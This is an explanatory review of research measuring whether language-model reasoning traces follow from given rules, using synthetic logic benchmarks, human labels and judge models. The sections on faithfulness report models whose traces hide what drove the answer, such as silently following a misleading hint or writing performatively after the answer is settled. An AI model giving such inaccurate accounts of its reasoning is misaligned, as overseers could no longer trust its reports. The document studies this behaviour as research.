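# How faithfully language models follow given rules in multi-step reasoning

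## What it means for a reasoning step to follow from given rules

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce text by predicting what comes next, one fragment at a time. People often give them rules to apply, such as a shipping policy, a tax code, or the terms of an insurance contract. To reach a conclusion, a model has to combine several of these rules with the facts of a case. Researchers study how often the steps it writes along the way follow from the rules and facts, and how often they only sound right.

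These written steps are usually called a chain of thought, or trace. A step is one claim or inference in the trace. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described a chain of thought as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps" and found that showing a large model a few worked examples with such steps improved its results on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Developers have since trained reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed), to write a long trace before answering. The reward often does not depend on what the trace contains. For example, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, note that the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero scores only the final answer and the output format. Such training favours traces that help to produce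 right answers, but it does not require any step to be sound.

### One parcel, two rules

Suppose a prompt, the text a user gives the model, contains two rules and a fact. The rules are that parcels over 20 kg go by road and that parcels sent by road need form B. The fact is that a particular parcel weighs 25 kg. The user asks which form that parcel needs.

All three sentences are premises, which are statements the reasoner takes as true for the task. Two of them are if-then rules. For example, "parcels over 20 kg go by road" means that *if* a parcel weighs over 20 kg, *then* it goes by road. Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion cannot be false while all the premises are true. The most basic way to reach such a conclusion is modus ponens, in which "Q" follows from "if P, then Q" and "P". The parcel weighs 25 kg, which is over 20 kg, so it goes by road. Applying modus ponens again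 with the form rule gives form B. This reasoning is correct for this prompt even if a real courier would send 25 kg parcels by air, because entailment concerns only the link between premises and conclusion.

A step is supported if it restates something in the prompt, or if it validly follows from the prompt and earlier supported steps. Any other step is unsupported. Here are six steps a model might write about the parcel.

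| Step | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "It weighs 25 kg, so it goes by road." | Yes | The road rule applies to the stated weight |
| "It weighs 25 kg, so it needs form B." | Yes, but it skips a link | The two rules together entail it |
| "It weighs more than 10 kg." | Yes, but it is useless | Neither rule depends on 10 kg |
| "Any parcel that needs form B goes by road." | No | It reverses the form rule |
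| "Road parcels need a signature, so this one does." | No | It relies on an invented rule |
| "Heavy parcels cost more, so this one will cost more." | No | It adds plausible world knowledge |

Researchers do not all agree on whether a trace may skip a link. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort researchers' standards into groundedness (the step agrees with the prompt), validity (the inference contains no error), coherence (earlier steps have supplied what this one needs) and utility (the step helps to reach the correct answer). By their definitions, the jump from 25 kg to form B is valid but incoherent, because the trace never mentions the road. They also call coherence subjective, and cite two groups of annotators who disagreed on whether a trace must state that a part of something is present in that thing. "Supported" corresponds roughly to grounded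 and valid, so the jump counts as supported. Some checkers are stricter. The program that Puduppully and colleagues use on arithmetic word problems accepts a step only if it uses exactly the quantities that the problem's structure prescribes, so it rejects a right value taken from the wrong quantity.

Reversed rules are easy to miss. Suppose the model writes "this parcel needs form B, so it goes by road", reversing the rule that parcels going by road need form B. The inference is invalid because the premises allow some parcels to go by air and need form B for another reason, such as containing batteries. But the claim that this parcel goes by road is true, and it follows from the premises in a different way. A grader will therefore catch the error only by checking the inference as well as the claim.

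An unsupported step can still be true, and heavy parcels usually do cost more. Such a step is a problem when the user needs conclusions based only on the policy. If the prompt contained the rule "parcels over 20 kg go by bicycle", the step "so this parcel goes by bicycle" would be supported, even though it is odd. A rule like this, whose conclusion contradicts common knowledge or the usual answer, is called a counterfactual rule.

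### Correct answers, context faithfulness and process faithfulness

The word "faithful" causes much confusion in this field. Lee and Hockenmaier found that most authors use it for consistency with the prompt and the earlier steps, while others use it for an accurate account of the model's internal reasoning. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) distinguishes context faithfulness, where the supplied text supports every step, from process faithfulness, where the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. When the supplied text consists of rules, context faithfulness can be called rule-faithfulness. Both properties are distinct from the correctness of the answer.

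*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes process faithfulness in terms of the route information takes from the prompt to the answer. In a faithful case, information passes from the prompt into the trace and from the trace into the answer, while in an unfaithful case some also passes directly from the prompt to the answer. In the paper's leading example, the prompt contains a misleading hint, and the model changes its answer to match it while the trace stays almost the same and never mentions the hint.

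With such a hint, the parcel example can illustrate each property without the other two. If the prompt ends with the remark that a colleague expects form B, the model may pick form B because of that remark but write that customs law requires form B for every heavy parcel. The answer is correct, but the trace relies on an invented rule and doesn't mention that the answer came from the remark.

In another case, the colleague expects form A. The model writes that the parcel goes by road and therefore needs form B, and then answers "form A". The rules support every step in the trace, but the answer is wrong and came from the colleague's hint.

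In the final case, there is no hint, and the model misreads the road rule. It writes that parcels over 20 kg go by air and that air parcels need form A, and it answers "form A" because of those steps. The trace is process-faithful because it accurately records the model's reasoning, but the answer is wrong and the rules don't support the reasoning.

Real traces are less tidy than these cases. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) studies nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and compares when a model's internal state settles on an answer with when the trace reaches it. These moments often differed, and in the most common mismatch the model kept writing after it had settled. A model could likewise lean towards form B before writing anything about roads, then write two well-supported steps that had little effect on its answer. Detecting this requires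 more than reading the steps. One has to intervene, for instance by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. Puduppully and colleagues also state that an invalid trace does not show that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

### Rules are not instructions

An instruction such as "Answer in French", which might be called a rule in everyday speech, applies directly to the output. An inferential rule is general and conditional, so a model must first work out whether the case at hand meets the condition. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Instruction Following*, objected that earlier tests of rule-following had mostly used instructions of the first kind, such as an order not to repeat a secret key.

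Sun and colleagues write such a rule as σ ⊢ φ, where σ is the condition, φ is the conclusion, and both contain variables. The rule holds if, for every substitution τ that replaces the variables with actual things, the truth of τ[σ] guarantees the truth of τ[φ]. In the road rule, σ is "x weighs over 20 kg" and φ is "x goes by road". Replacing x with this parcel turns σ into "this parcel weighs over 20 kg", which is true given the prompt, and φ into the conclusion "this parcel goes by road".

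A model can therefore fail in two ways. If the prompt also includes a rule that parcels containing liquids need form C, that rule is a distractor rule, because it is correct in the courier's business but has no bearing on this parcel. The road rule and the form rule are relevant rules. A model that gives the parcel form C has made what Sun and colleagues call a triggering error, because it chose a rule that does not apply. A model that chooses the road rule but concludes that the parcel goes by air has made an execution error. In their benchmark, only one of the supplied rules applies to each question. The parcel needs two in sequence, and a model working step by step cannot match the form rule to the parcel until it has established that the parcel goes by road.

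The distinction between rules and instructions is not perfectly sharp. The instruction "If the user writes in French, answer in French" has a condition to match, like a rule. But its result is an act, which cannot be true or false, so it makes no sense to ask whether the premises entail it.

### Why a rate needs a denominator

The rate of unsupported steps depends on how a trace is divided. For example, a trace might read "The parcel weighs over 20 kg, so it goes by road and needs form B. Heavy parcels cost more." If each sentence is a step, one of the two steps is unsupported, or 50%. If each claim is a step (over 20 kg, by road, form B, higher cost), the rate is 25%. Researchers divide traces at sentences or blank lines, by grammatical analysis, or by asking another language model. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that simple rules can give steps of inconsistent size. A model can also lower its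 rate without reasoning any better by adding remarks like "it weighs more than 10 kg". The rate also depends on the detector, which may be a program, a person or a judge model (a language model that labels the steps of another model's trace).

The unsupported-step rate is the share of all steps that are unsupported. The share of traces that contain at least one unsupported step is usually much larger. If each step independently has a 3% chance of being unsupported, about 46% of 20-step traces (1 − 0.97^20) will contain at least one unsupported step. The figure is about 14% for 5-step traces and 95% for 100-step traces.

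Papers also use other denominators. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems, and on the hardest ones, 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. The model got 58% of those problems right, so correct answers with invalid traces made up about 18% of all its attempts at them.

The 46% figure assumes that unsupported steps occur independently. This is unrealistic, partly because any step that builds on an unsupported step is by definition unsupported too. If a model writes, without support from the rules, that heavy parcels go by air, everything it derives from that claim is also unsupported. Suppose 100 traces have 20 steps each, and 60 of the 2,000 steps are unsupported. Those 60 steps could be spread over as many as 60 traces or concentrated in as few as three. A 3% rate of unsupported steps could therefore mean that anywhere from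 3% to 60% of the traces here contain one.

Measurements confirm that models make errors more often after an earlier mistake. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave models, including GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), tasks that require exact tracking of a changing state, such as the order of items in a list. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, inserted mistakes into the record of a running sum and found that later accuracy fell, although models that reasoned before each answer were largely unaffected.

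If only the preceding step matters, this changes the calculation less than one might expect. The two rates from Guo and colleagues then imply an overall error rate of about 3.3%, with an error in 47% of 20-step traces, compared with 49% if steps were independent. Differences between problems can matter more. If half the problems have no risk of error and the other half have a 6% risk per step, the overall rate is still 3%, but only about 35% of 20-step traces contain an unsupported step.

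Some steps in a trace are also harder than others. A model is more likely to choose the wrong rule than to miscopy the parcel's weight. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that a small number of decisions account for most of the risk of error in a long text, and that this number grows more slowly than the text does. If so, reliability falls with length much more slowly than repeated multiplication suggests. They present this as a synthesis of other people's findings and have not fitted it to data. Their argument also concerns how risk grows with length. At a fixed length, uneven difficulty has only a slight effect. If four steps each have a 15% chance of being unsupported and sixteen have none, the average is 3%, and 48% of traces contain an unsupported step.

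Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models as agents, which carry out tasks by operating software. Multiplying the pass rates of the separate subtasks underestimated how often the models passed chains of 20 subtasks by 33 percentage points. A subtask is much larger than a step in a trace. The grading probably explains part of the gap, because it checks only the end of the chain and the earlier results on which the end depends, so a run can pass without completing every subtask.

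## Logic problems in which a program checks every step

A program can determine whether a step follows from the given rules if the rules, facts and step are in a formal language. Prompts and the model's reasoning are in English, so researchers generate each problem in logic and then translate it into simple sentences. The model writes its reasoning in the same style, and a program converts it back into logic and tries to prove each sentence.

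### How PrOntoQA builds a problem and checks a proof

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2023) introduced PrOntoQA, a widely used dataset of this kind. Its generator starts with a chain of 3 to 10 concepts, each a subtype of the next. In one example, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals and mammals are vertebrates. Concepts can also have properties; for instance, carnivores are not herbivorous. Each statement is a rule that can be written in logic, so "cats are carnivores" becomes ∀x(cat(x) → carnivore(x)), which means that anything that is a cat is a carnivore.

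Next, the generator places a named individual in the hierarchy, say "Fae is a cat", and walks upwards. Each move, or hop, applies one rule by modus ponens. The generator stops after a set number of hops and turns the last conclusion into a true-or-false question, such as whether Fae is not herbivorous. A small grammar turns all of this into sentences. The prompt also contains eight solved problems, which show the language model the wording the program can parse.

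In an early version of the problems, the property in question appeared in only one rule, so a model could find the answer by checking that rule for the word "not" and ignoring everything else. InstructGPT, which is OpenAI's GPT-3 with further training on human feedback, predicted the answers to these problems almost perfectly. Saparov and He therefore added a distractor rule that gives the opposite property to an unrelated concept, for example that no insect is a vertebrate.

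They also varied how the worlds relate to the real one. Fictional worlds use made-up concepts such as "wumpus", which a model can have no prior knowledge of. True worlds come from three hierarchies that the researchers wrote by hand to match reality. False worlds arrange real words at random, which produces counterfactual rules such as "All mammals are cats".

To check a trace, the program parses each sentence into logic. It accepts a sentence that appears in the prompt or that it has already proved. Otherwise it looks for a rule with a matching conclusion and tries to prove that rule's condition in the same way. If the sentence is itself a general rule, such as "cats are mammals", the program looks for a chain of given rules that leads from cats to mammals. Only accepted sentences become premises for later ones. A sentence that the grammar cannot parse counts as wrong.

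Each step gets up to three labels. A step is strictly valid if the program can prove it using only the kinds of inference found in the model proofs, broadly valid if the proof also requires combining two general rules into a third, and invalid otherwise. It is atomic if it takes exactly one inference. It is misleading if it departs from the shortest route to the answer, and correct otherwise. In the table, Fae is a cat, the rules are those given above, and the goal is to show that Fae is not herbivorous.

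| Already written | Next step | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Fae is a cat; cats are carnivores | Fae is a carnivore | Strictly valid, atomic, correct |
| Fae is a carnivore; carnivores are mammals | Fae is a mammal | Strictly valid, atomic, misleading |
| Fae is a cat | Fae is not herbivorous | Strictly valid, non-atomic, correct |
| Fae is a carnivore | Fae is a vertebrate | Strictly valid, non-atomic, misleading |
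| Fae is a cat | No cat is herbivorous | Broadly valid, correct |
| Fae is a cat | Every cat is a mammal | Broadly valid, misleading |
| Fae is a carnivore | Every carnivore is a cat | Invalid |

Only the last of these steps is unsupported. A misleading step obeys the rules but does not help.

Saparov and He call the kind of step in the first row canonical. They count a proof as correct if a path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, and their four measures differ in which steps they accept. Strict proof accuracy allows only canonical steps. "Skip" proof accuracy also allows correct steps that leave out an intermediate step. Broad proof accuracy allows canonical and broadly valid steps. Valid proof accuracy, the loosest, allows any strictly or broadly valid step.

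Under all of these measures, a trace can contain several invalid steps and still count as a correct proof, as long as the path to the conclusion avoids them. Under the loosest measure, a trace could even pass by jumping straight from the premises to the right conclusion, because that jump is a single non-atomic step. Across 48 experiments, this measure agreed most closely with answer accuracy, and Saparov and He concluded that answer accuracy is a good measure of reasoning. But the agreement partly follows from the definition, since a trace that states the right conclusion will usually pass.

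### What GPT-3 and InstructGPT got wrong

Saparov and He ran their main tests in September 2022 on the original GPT-3 and five later variants, with 400 problems for each combination of settings. Only the variant they call InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) did better than chance. Larger models made invalid steps less often.

In 5-hop problems about fictional worlds, 93.2% of InstructGPT's steps were strictly valid, 2.4% were broadly valid and 5.9% were invalid. These published figures total 101.5%, so at least one must be slightly off, and the true share of invalid steps was probably between 4.4% and 5.9%. Each step is one sentence. A five-hop reference proof has 11 sentences, six of which only copy a fact or rule from the prompt. Copying is easier than inferring, so counting those sentences probably lowers the share of invalid steps.

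Whole proofs failed much more often. When the prompt listed the rules in the reverse of the order the proof needs, InstructGPT's valid proof accuracy on these problems was 54.5%, about chance. This result alone doesn't show that the model had trouble with anything except validity, because a 5% risk of an invalid step at each of 11 steps would put at least one in 43% of traces.

Looking at where each failed proof first went wrong distinguishes the two explanations. Saparov and He found the first non-canonical step in every incorrect proof. For InstructGPT, it was usually a valid, atomic step in an unhelpful direction, far more often than an invalid one. The model therefore had more trouble choosing the next step than making a valid one. In smaller models, the first non-canonical step was more often invalid or skipped a link.

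One published failure shows how a poor choice of rule can lead to an unsupported step. InstructGPT was asked whether Alex is hot. It correctly derived that Alex is a dumpus, and the prompt contained a rule that dumpuses are not hot. Instead of using that rule, the model applied two other given rules and concluded that Alex is a vumpus and then a numpus. No rule in the prompt applied to numpuses, and the model invented one, "Numpuses are jompuses". It then reasoned in a circle and gave the wrong answer.

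InstructGPT sometimes returned to the correct proof after taking misleading or invalid steps, so some of its correct proofs contain such steps. The longer it stayed away from the correct proof, the less likely it was to return. Two attempts to improve its accuracy made no significant difference, though each test used only 100 problems. Sampling 40 traces and choosing the most probable proof gave an accuracy of 56%, and showing the model examples of a search that backtracks from dead ends gave 55%.

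Accuracy also depended on the type of world. InstructGPT did about as well in false worlds as in fictional ones, or slightly worse. It did much better in true worlds, where its accuracy did not fall when the number of hops rose from 3 to 5. Saparov and He attribute this to the model using what it already knew to skip hops. The program cannot detect this, because a remembered conclusion looks the same as a derived one if the rules entail both.

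McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, tested nine leading models from December 2023 to June 2025 on these questions, using problems with one to three hops, set in false worlds with distractors. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, had near-perfect scores. They also checked the traces, but their program only looks for the required facts and rules in the required order. It ignores everything in between, so an invented rule between two required steps would not affect the result. The test therefore can't measure a rate of unsupported steps to compare with the 2022 figure.

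Their work also shows how hard it is to parse the traces of models that don't keep to a fixed wording. To avoid counting unfamiliar phrasing as an error, they wrote 118 search patterns and reviewed 835 responses by hand.

Right answers on PrOntoQA are weak evidence that a model followed the rules. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes a shortcut that solves every problem in the dataset without logic, by moving at each fork to the concept that the prompt mentions most often. The problems are also short. According to *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), the released data stop at 4 to 5 hops, and the original generator cannot go further because it has only 17 concept names. The same paper describes a rebuilt version with up to 64 hops, in which an independent solver confirms the answer and depth of every problem.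 That version scores only the true-or-false answers and does not check the model's steps.

### Invented facts and rules on ProofWriter

ProofWriter, which Tafjord, Dalvi and Clark released in 2021, is another synthetic dataset of facts and rules, but its rules are more varied. Some have two conditions, as in "if something is nice and green then it is white". In the version discussed here, a statement may be provable, disprovable or neither, and proofs need up to five hops.

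Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, tested PaLM 540B, a large Google model from 2022, on ProofWriter problems, leaving out those whose answer is "unknown". The model kept its accuracy as proofs grew longer. To find out why, they checked by hand its chain-of-thought proofs for 50 of the hardest problems it had answered correctly. Only 28% of the proofs were correct. In 48% of the cases, the main fault was an invented fact or rule. The other common faults were ignoring one of a rule's two conditions and drawing a conclusion that did not follow.

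These figures are shares of traces with correct answers, so they are not comparable with the PrOntoQA figures of 4.4% to 5.9%, which are shares of steps. With only 50 traces, the share of correct proofs could plausibly be from about 18% to 42%.

In one of their examples, the model was asked whether a bear sees a squirrel. The prompt stated that the bear sees the mouse, that anyone who sees the mouse chases the bear, and that anyone who chases the bear sees the squirrel. The correct proof therefore includes the odd conclusion that the bear chases itself. The model instead wrote that the bear chases the mouse, then invented a rule that anyone who chases the mouse sees the squirrel. Both steps sound more natural than the correct ones, and the model's final answer was right.

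One example of an invented fact is less clear-cut. The model wrote that the facts state that the bear likes the cow. The prompt contained no such fact, but the rules entail it in two hops. Kazemi and colleagues counted this as a hallucination because the model gave a false source for the claim. A program like PrOntoQA's, which tests only whether a sentence is provable, would accept the claim as a step that skips a link. The two methods can therefore disagree about the same trace even when both are applied correctly.

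ProofWriter also has patterns that let a model guess the answer. In 9.2% of the problems that need at least one hop, the statement to prove is identical to a rule's conclusion, and 98.9% of those statements are provable. Most statements that contain "not" are disprovable. Kazemi and colleagues suspect that the model picked up such patterns and used its invented facts and rules as shortcuts to answers it could guess.

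In the same study, some prompts contained example proofs written backwards, from the goal to the facts. With these prompts, the model's answer accuracy stayed about the same, but its proofs became substantially worse.

### Models trained only on valid traces

The ProofWriter result doesn't show whether invalid proofs come from bad habits that a model learned from ordinary text. Puduppully and colleagues removed that possibility by training small models from scratch. Their arithmetic problems came from iGSM, a generator that records which quantities depend on which. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, and the model must find the number of organs in the marsh. The given facts act as rules for computing one quantity from others. Arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 equals 16.

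The models had 124 million parameters and a design based on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The main model trained on about 51 million problems with at most 15 operations each. Every trace in its training data was valid and contained no unnecessary steps. The researchers tested it on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty, including levels beyond its training range.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | All invalid traces |
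|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5% of correct answers) | 49 (1.2% of all traces) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) | 810 (19.8%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) | 2,361 (57.6%) |

Almost every trace was valid on problems within the training range. The model produced invalid traces more and more often on problems with 20 and 23 operations, which were longer than any it had trained on, even when its answers were right.

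Some of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations do not contain what a reader would call a reasoning error. The program could not parse 352 of the 750. A step used the wrong quantity in 377, and none failed on arithmetic. The final answer was usually still correct because the wrong quantity led to the right value (234 traces) or a later step multiplied the error by zero (119 traces).

The 31.6% therefore depends on how strict the checker is. If unparseable traces count as sound, the share falls to 16.8%. If the checker also accepts steps that reach the right value from the wrong quantity, because the premises entail that value, the share falls to 6.9%. But the checker does not test whether a step adds or multiplies its inputs, which helps explain how 109 traces at this level passed as valid but had wrong answers.

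The result was consistent across training runs. Two runs of the same recipe differed by more than ten percentage points in answer accuracy at 23 operations, but in both, 68% of correct answers had a valid trace. Training for twice as long raised that share only to 71%.

Puduppully and colleagues also examined how well their model chose its steps, which was InstructGPT's main weakness. The model almost never computed a quantity it did not need. However, every training question had asked about the last quantity in a chain of dependencies, so the model could have avoided unnecessary steps simply by computing towards the end of the chain. When the researchers kept the text of a 20-operation problem but asked about a different quantity, the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions included an unnecessary step rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In larger worlds with more irrelevant statements,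 it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the unnecessary steps belonged to the chain for the original question.

Further experiments changed the training traces. A model trained on traces from unrelated problems never wrote a valid trace, yet it answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly. A model trained to answer without a trace got 88%. In another experiment, however, the researchers shuffled the words in the first 30% of each training trace's sentences. The model trained on these traces also wrote no valid traces, but it solved 75% of 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model without traces. A trace that fails the check can evidently still help a model find the answer.

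How far this carries over to large commercial models is unknown. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly, because their models were tiny and trained only on these problems.

### When a language model translates the trace

Large reasoning models write long traces in free-form English, which a small grammar cannot parse. People or judge models can label the steps directly, or a language model can turn the trace into a structure that a program can check.

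Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, did this with traces from three open-weight models (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2) on grid puzzles. GPT-5.2 first lists the claims in a trace. For each claim, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then either identifies one rule application that links it to earlier claims or treats it as simply stated. If the rule needs a premise that is missing from the trace, GPT-5-mini inserts a placeholder for it. In the parcel example, a trace that went straight from 25 kg to form B could get a placeholder for the missing claim that the parcel goes by road.

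In the exact part of this check, a program compares claims such as "there is a tent in row 2, column 3" with the puzzle's clues or solution. It tests whether a claim is true, not whether the model had grounds for it, so a lucky guess passes. The program skips claims about the state of a half-finished grid, which made up less than 15% of claims on average.

No program checks the links between claims. Berdoz and colleagues inspected 200 links by hand and found 151 (75.5%) fully correct. Most of the faulty links lacked a premise. This makes unsupported steps hard to count, because a premise that the extracting model left out looks the same as one that the reasoning model never supplied.

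On one puzzle, Tents, 90% of the checkable claims were correct in 35 traces that solved the puzzle, compared with 78% in 10 failed traces of matching size. Across 85 solved puzzles, claims were also more accurate in traces where a larger share of them fed into the solution (a correlation of 0.58). Berdoz and colleagues infer that exploration away from the solution is a major source of errors. Such exploration resembles InstructGPT's detours in PrOntoQA, but a correlation cannot show whether it caused the errors or the reverse.

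In *VeryTrace*, Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) also try to check the inferences. A language model translates the trace into typed steps. Each step computes a value, adopts an assumption, makes a deduction or states the conclusion, and it must list the earlier facts and steps it depends on. A program checks that those premises exist and come earlier, and it reruns any calculation that the language model wrote as executable code. Each deduction must name an inference pattern, such as modus ponens, or use a catch-all category if none fits. But a judge model, not the program, decides whether the conclusion of a deduction follows.

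The program's share of the checking depends heavily on the subject. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it checked 80.7% of the calculation steps. On CLUTRR, where a model works out family relationships from a short story, it checked only 2.8%. Reasoning with rules in ordinary language is closer to CLUTRR than to competition mathematics, so the judge model would do most of the checking on problems like the parcel example.

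Translation can also hide errors. If the translating model sees a trace that breaks one of the problem's constraints, it may omit that constraint to make the trace look consistent. Zhong and colleagues therefore have a model extract the facts, assumptions and constraints from the prompt before any model translates the trace. But they also instruct the translating model to add further assumptions it finds in the trace. If a trace about the parcel relies on an invented rule that road parcels need a signature, the translator could list that rule as an assumption. The judge model checks whether an assumption is consistent with the context, and the invented rule contradicts nothing there, so every step that uses it could pass. This matters more when the goal is to measure whether a model kept to the given rules than when the goal is a correct answer to a mathematics problem, where background knowledge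 is welcome.

Some mistranslations are easier to catch. McGinness and Baumgartner had small models translate PrOntoQA problems into logic for a solver, and gave the solver both the question and its negation. Each problem has a definite answer, so exactly one of the two should be compatible with the premises. If the solver gave the same result for both, the translation was wrong. This test checks the translation of the problem, but a trace has no such built-in check.

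Zhong and colleagues use their checker, VeryTrace, mainly to send errors back to the model for repair. With up to five rounds of checking, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking's success rate on robot-planning tasks rose from 60% to 89%. A checker can be useful for repair even if it isn't accurate enough to measure an error rate. On a separate set of school mathematics solutions already labeled for errors, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones.

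Error rates of this size matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose that 5 of every 100 traces contain an error. A checker with these error rates would flag about 4.5 of the 5 flawed traces and about 11 of the 95 sound ones. It would therefore flag roughly 15% of all traces, three times the true error rate, and most of the flagged traces would be sound. If half the traces were flawed, the same checker would flag 51%, almost exactly the true rate.

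## Ordinary-language reasoning checked by people and by other models

Researchers have used automatic similarity scores, human annotators and judge models to check the steps in reasoning about texts that are hard to translate into logic, such as contracts, exam passages and encyclopedia articles.

### Scores based on similar wording

In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried to score traces without human labels, using a set of 18 scores. Many of them use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings match, with 1 as the maximum. To calculate how well a step aligns with the prompt, ROSCOE finds the prompt sentence most similar to the step, adds 1 to their cosine similarity and divides by 2. One of its faithfulness scores is the average alignment of all the steps in a trace. For another score,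 a model trained to recognise contradictions compares every step with every sentence in the prompt.

Neither score tests entailment. In the parcel example, the reversed rule "any parcel that needs form B goes by road" uses almost the same words as the real rule, so it would probably align well. The invented rule that road parcels need a signature contradicts nothing in the prompt, so the contradiction score would probably miss it.

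Golovneva and colleagues tested the ROSCOE scores on correct traces in which they had planted errors, and on real model traces annotated by five experts. They used Somers' D, which is 1 if a score always ranks sound traces above flawed ones and 0 if it does no better than chance. The best scores reached 0.79 to 1.00 on planted errors but only 0.54 to 0.82 on the annotated traces. These are the highest values across many scores and error types, so a single score chosen in advance would probably do worse. The lowest planted-error result, 0.79, was for ProofWriter, the dataset of facts and rules, where the contradiction scores reached only 0.29.

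The scores also lack a common cut-off. A threshold of about 0.95 on one score separated traces with repeated steps from sound ones in one dataset, but would have flagged almost every sound trace in another. ROSCOE can therefore help rank traces within a dataset, but it must be recalibrated for each new dataset before it can give a rate of unsupported steps.

### Human labels for facts and for logic

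In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) had people label reasoning steps. The main part of their dataset, REVEAL, contains 1,002 reasoning traces with 3,360 one-sentence steps. Three older models generated the traces: Flan-PaLM 540B, Flan-UL2 and the GPT-3 variant text-davinci-003. Five annotators judged each trace.

In REVEAL, annotators check facts and logic separately. If a step introduces a fact, they compare it with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs. If a step draws an inference, they check whether it follows from the question and earlier steps, assuming that the facts in those steps are true. For example, if a trace overstated the population of Texas and concluded that Texas has more people than California, annotators would mark the population figure as wrong but the inference as correct.

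The models did much better at logic than at basing factual steps on the paragraphs. At least one factual step lacked full support in 77.3% of traces, while 18.5% of traces contained a logical error. The paragraphs fully supported 43.8% of factual steps, and 87.5% of logical steps were correct.

The factual figures do not measure context faithfulness, because the models answered from memory and the researchers retrieved the evidence paragraphs afterwards. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 of the steps labeled unsupported and found that 21 were true.

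The logic labels are closer to a test of whether steps follow from what came before, but they are undefined for steps after a logical error. The share of faulty logical steps would be higher than 12.5% if every later step that relied on an error also counted as unsupported.

The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones. In 18% of all traces collected, at least one step had no label that three of the five annotators agreed on. Jacovi and colleagues moved these traces to a separate set, so the rates above exclude the cases people found hardest to judge.

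### Why a share of failures is not a rate

*Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examined failures by text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and Google's Bard on logic datasets. In 27.46% of the failures, the model hallucinated, meaning that it used evidence that contradicted the given text or could not be verified from it. In 33.26%, the model chose the wrong facts or ignored necessary ones.

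The 27.46% is a share of failures only, so it is not the overall rate at which models invent things. If a model fails on 100 of 1,000 problems, 27.46% of failures is about 27 traces, or 2.7% of the total. If it fails on 600, the same percentage is about 165 traces, or 16.5% of the total. Neither figure measures how many steps in those traces were unsupported, and both leave out any hallucinations in successful cases.

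The failure rate also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. On the EntailmentBank dataset, text-davinci-003 answered 93% of questions correctly, but only 29% of its responses had both a correct answer and a correct, complete explanation.

Measuring hallucination as a share of failures can make a weak model look good, because frequent failures of other kinds lower that share. ChatGPT ranked best of the three models at avoiding hallucination in deductive and inductive problems, although its answers to those problems were the least accurate.

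### How GRACE collects and labels traces

GRACE (Pham et al., 2026) is closer to the situation of a user who supplies a policy and expects the model to follow it. Before they reason, the models receive the relevant text and are told to use nothing else. They write numbered steps and cite the passage each one is based on.

The questions come from four datasets. ReClor, drawn from American graduate and law school admission tests, and LogiQA, drawn from Chinese civil service exams, ask for deductions from a short passage. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki below) give a model several Wikipedia passages, some of them irrelevant, and require it to combine facts from more than one. Many exam questions ask about new hypothetical facts, such as what would weaken an argument. A judge model removed questions that could not be answered from the passage alone. These made up most of the questions cut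 from the exam datasets, which shrank by 65% for ReClor and 52% for LogiQA.

Ten models produced about 160,000 traces with more than 640,000 steps. Eight were open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4o-mini (2024) and Gemini 3 Flash.

A step in GRACE is larger than a step in PrOntoQA, where a program checks one short sentence at a time. The median exam trace in GRACE's test set has 5 steps and 236 words, or nearly 50 words per step. A step counts as supported only if every claim in it is supported, so one unsupported remark is enough to fail an otherwise sound step.

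Three open-weight judge models labeled every step, and all three agreed on whether the step was supported in 79.2% of cases. Pham and colleagues drew a training set of 6,915 traces mainly from cases of high agreement. For the test set of 437 traces and 2,044 steps, they chose traces on which the judges disagreed, to keep the benchmark difficult.

Four people, working in two pairs, labeled the test set. The members of each pair labeled the same traces independently, and a fifth person settled disagreements.

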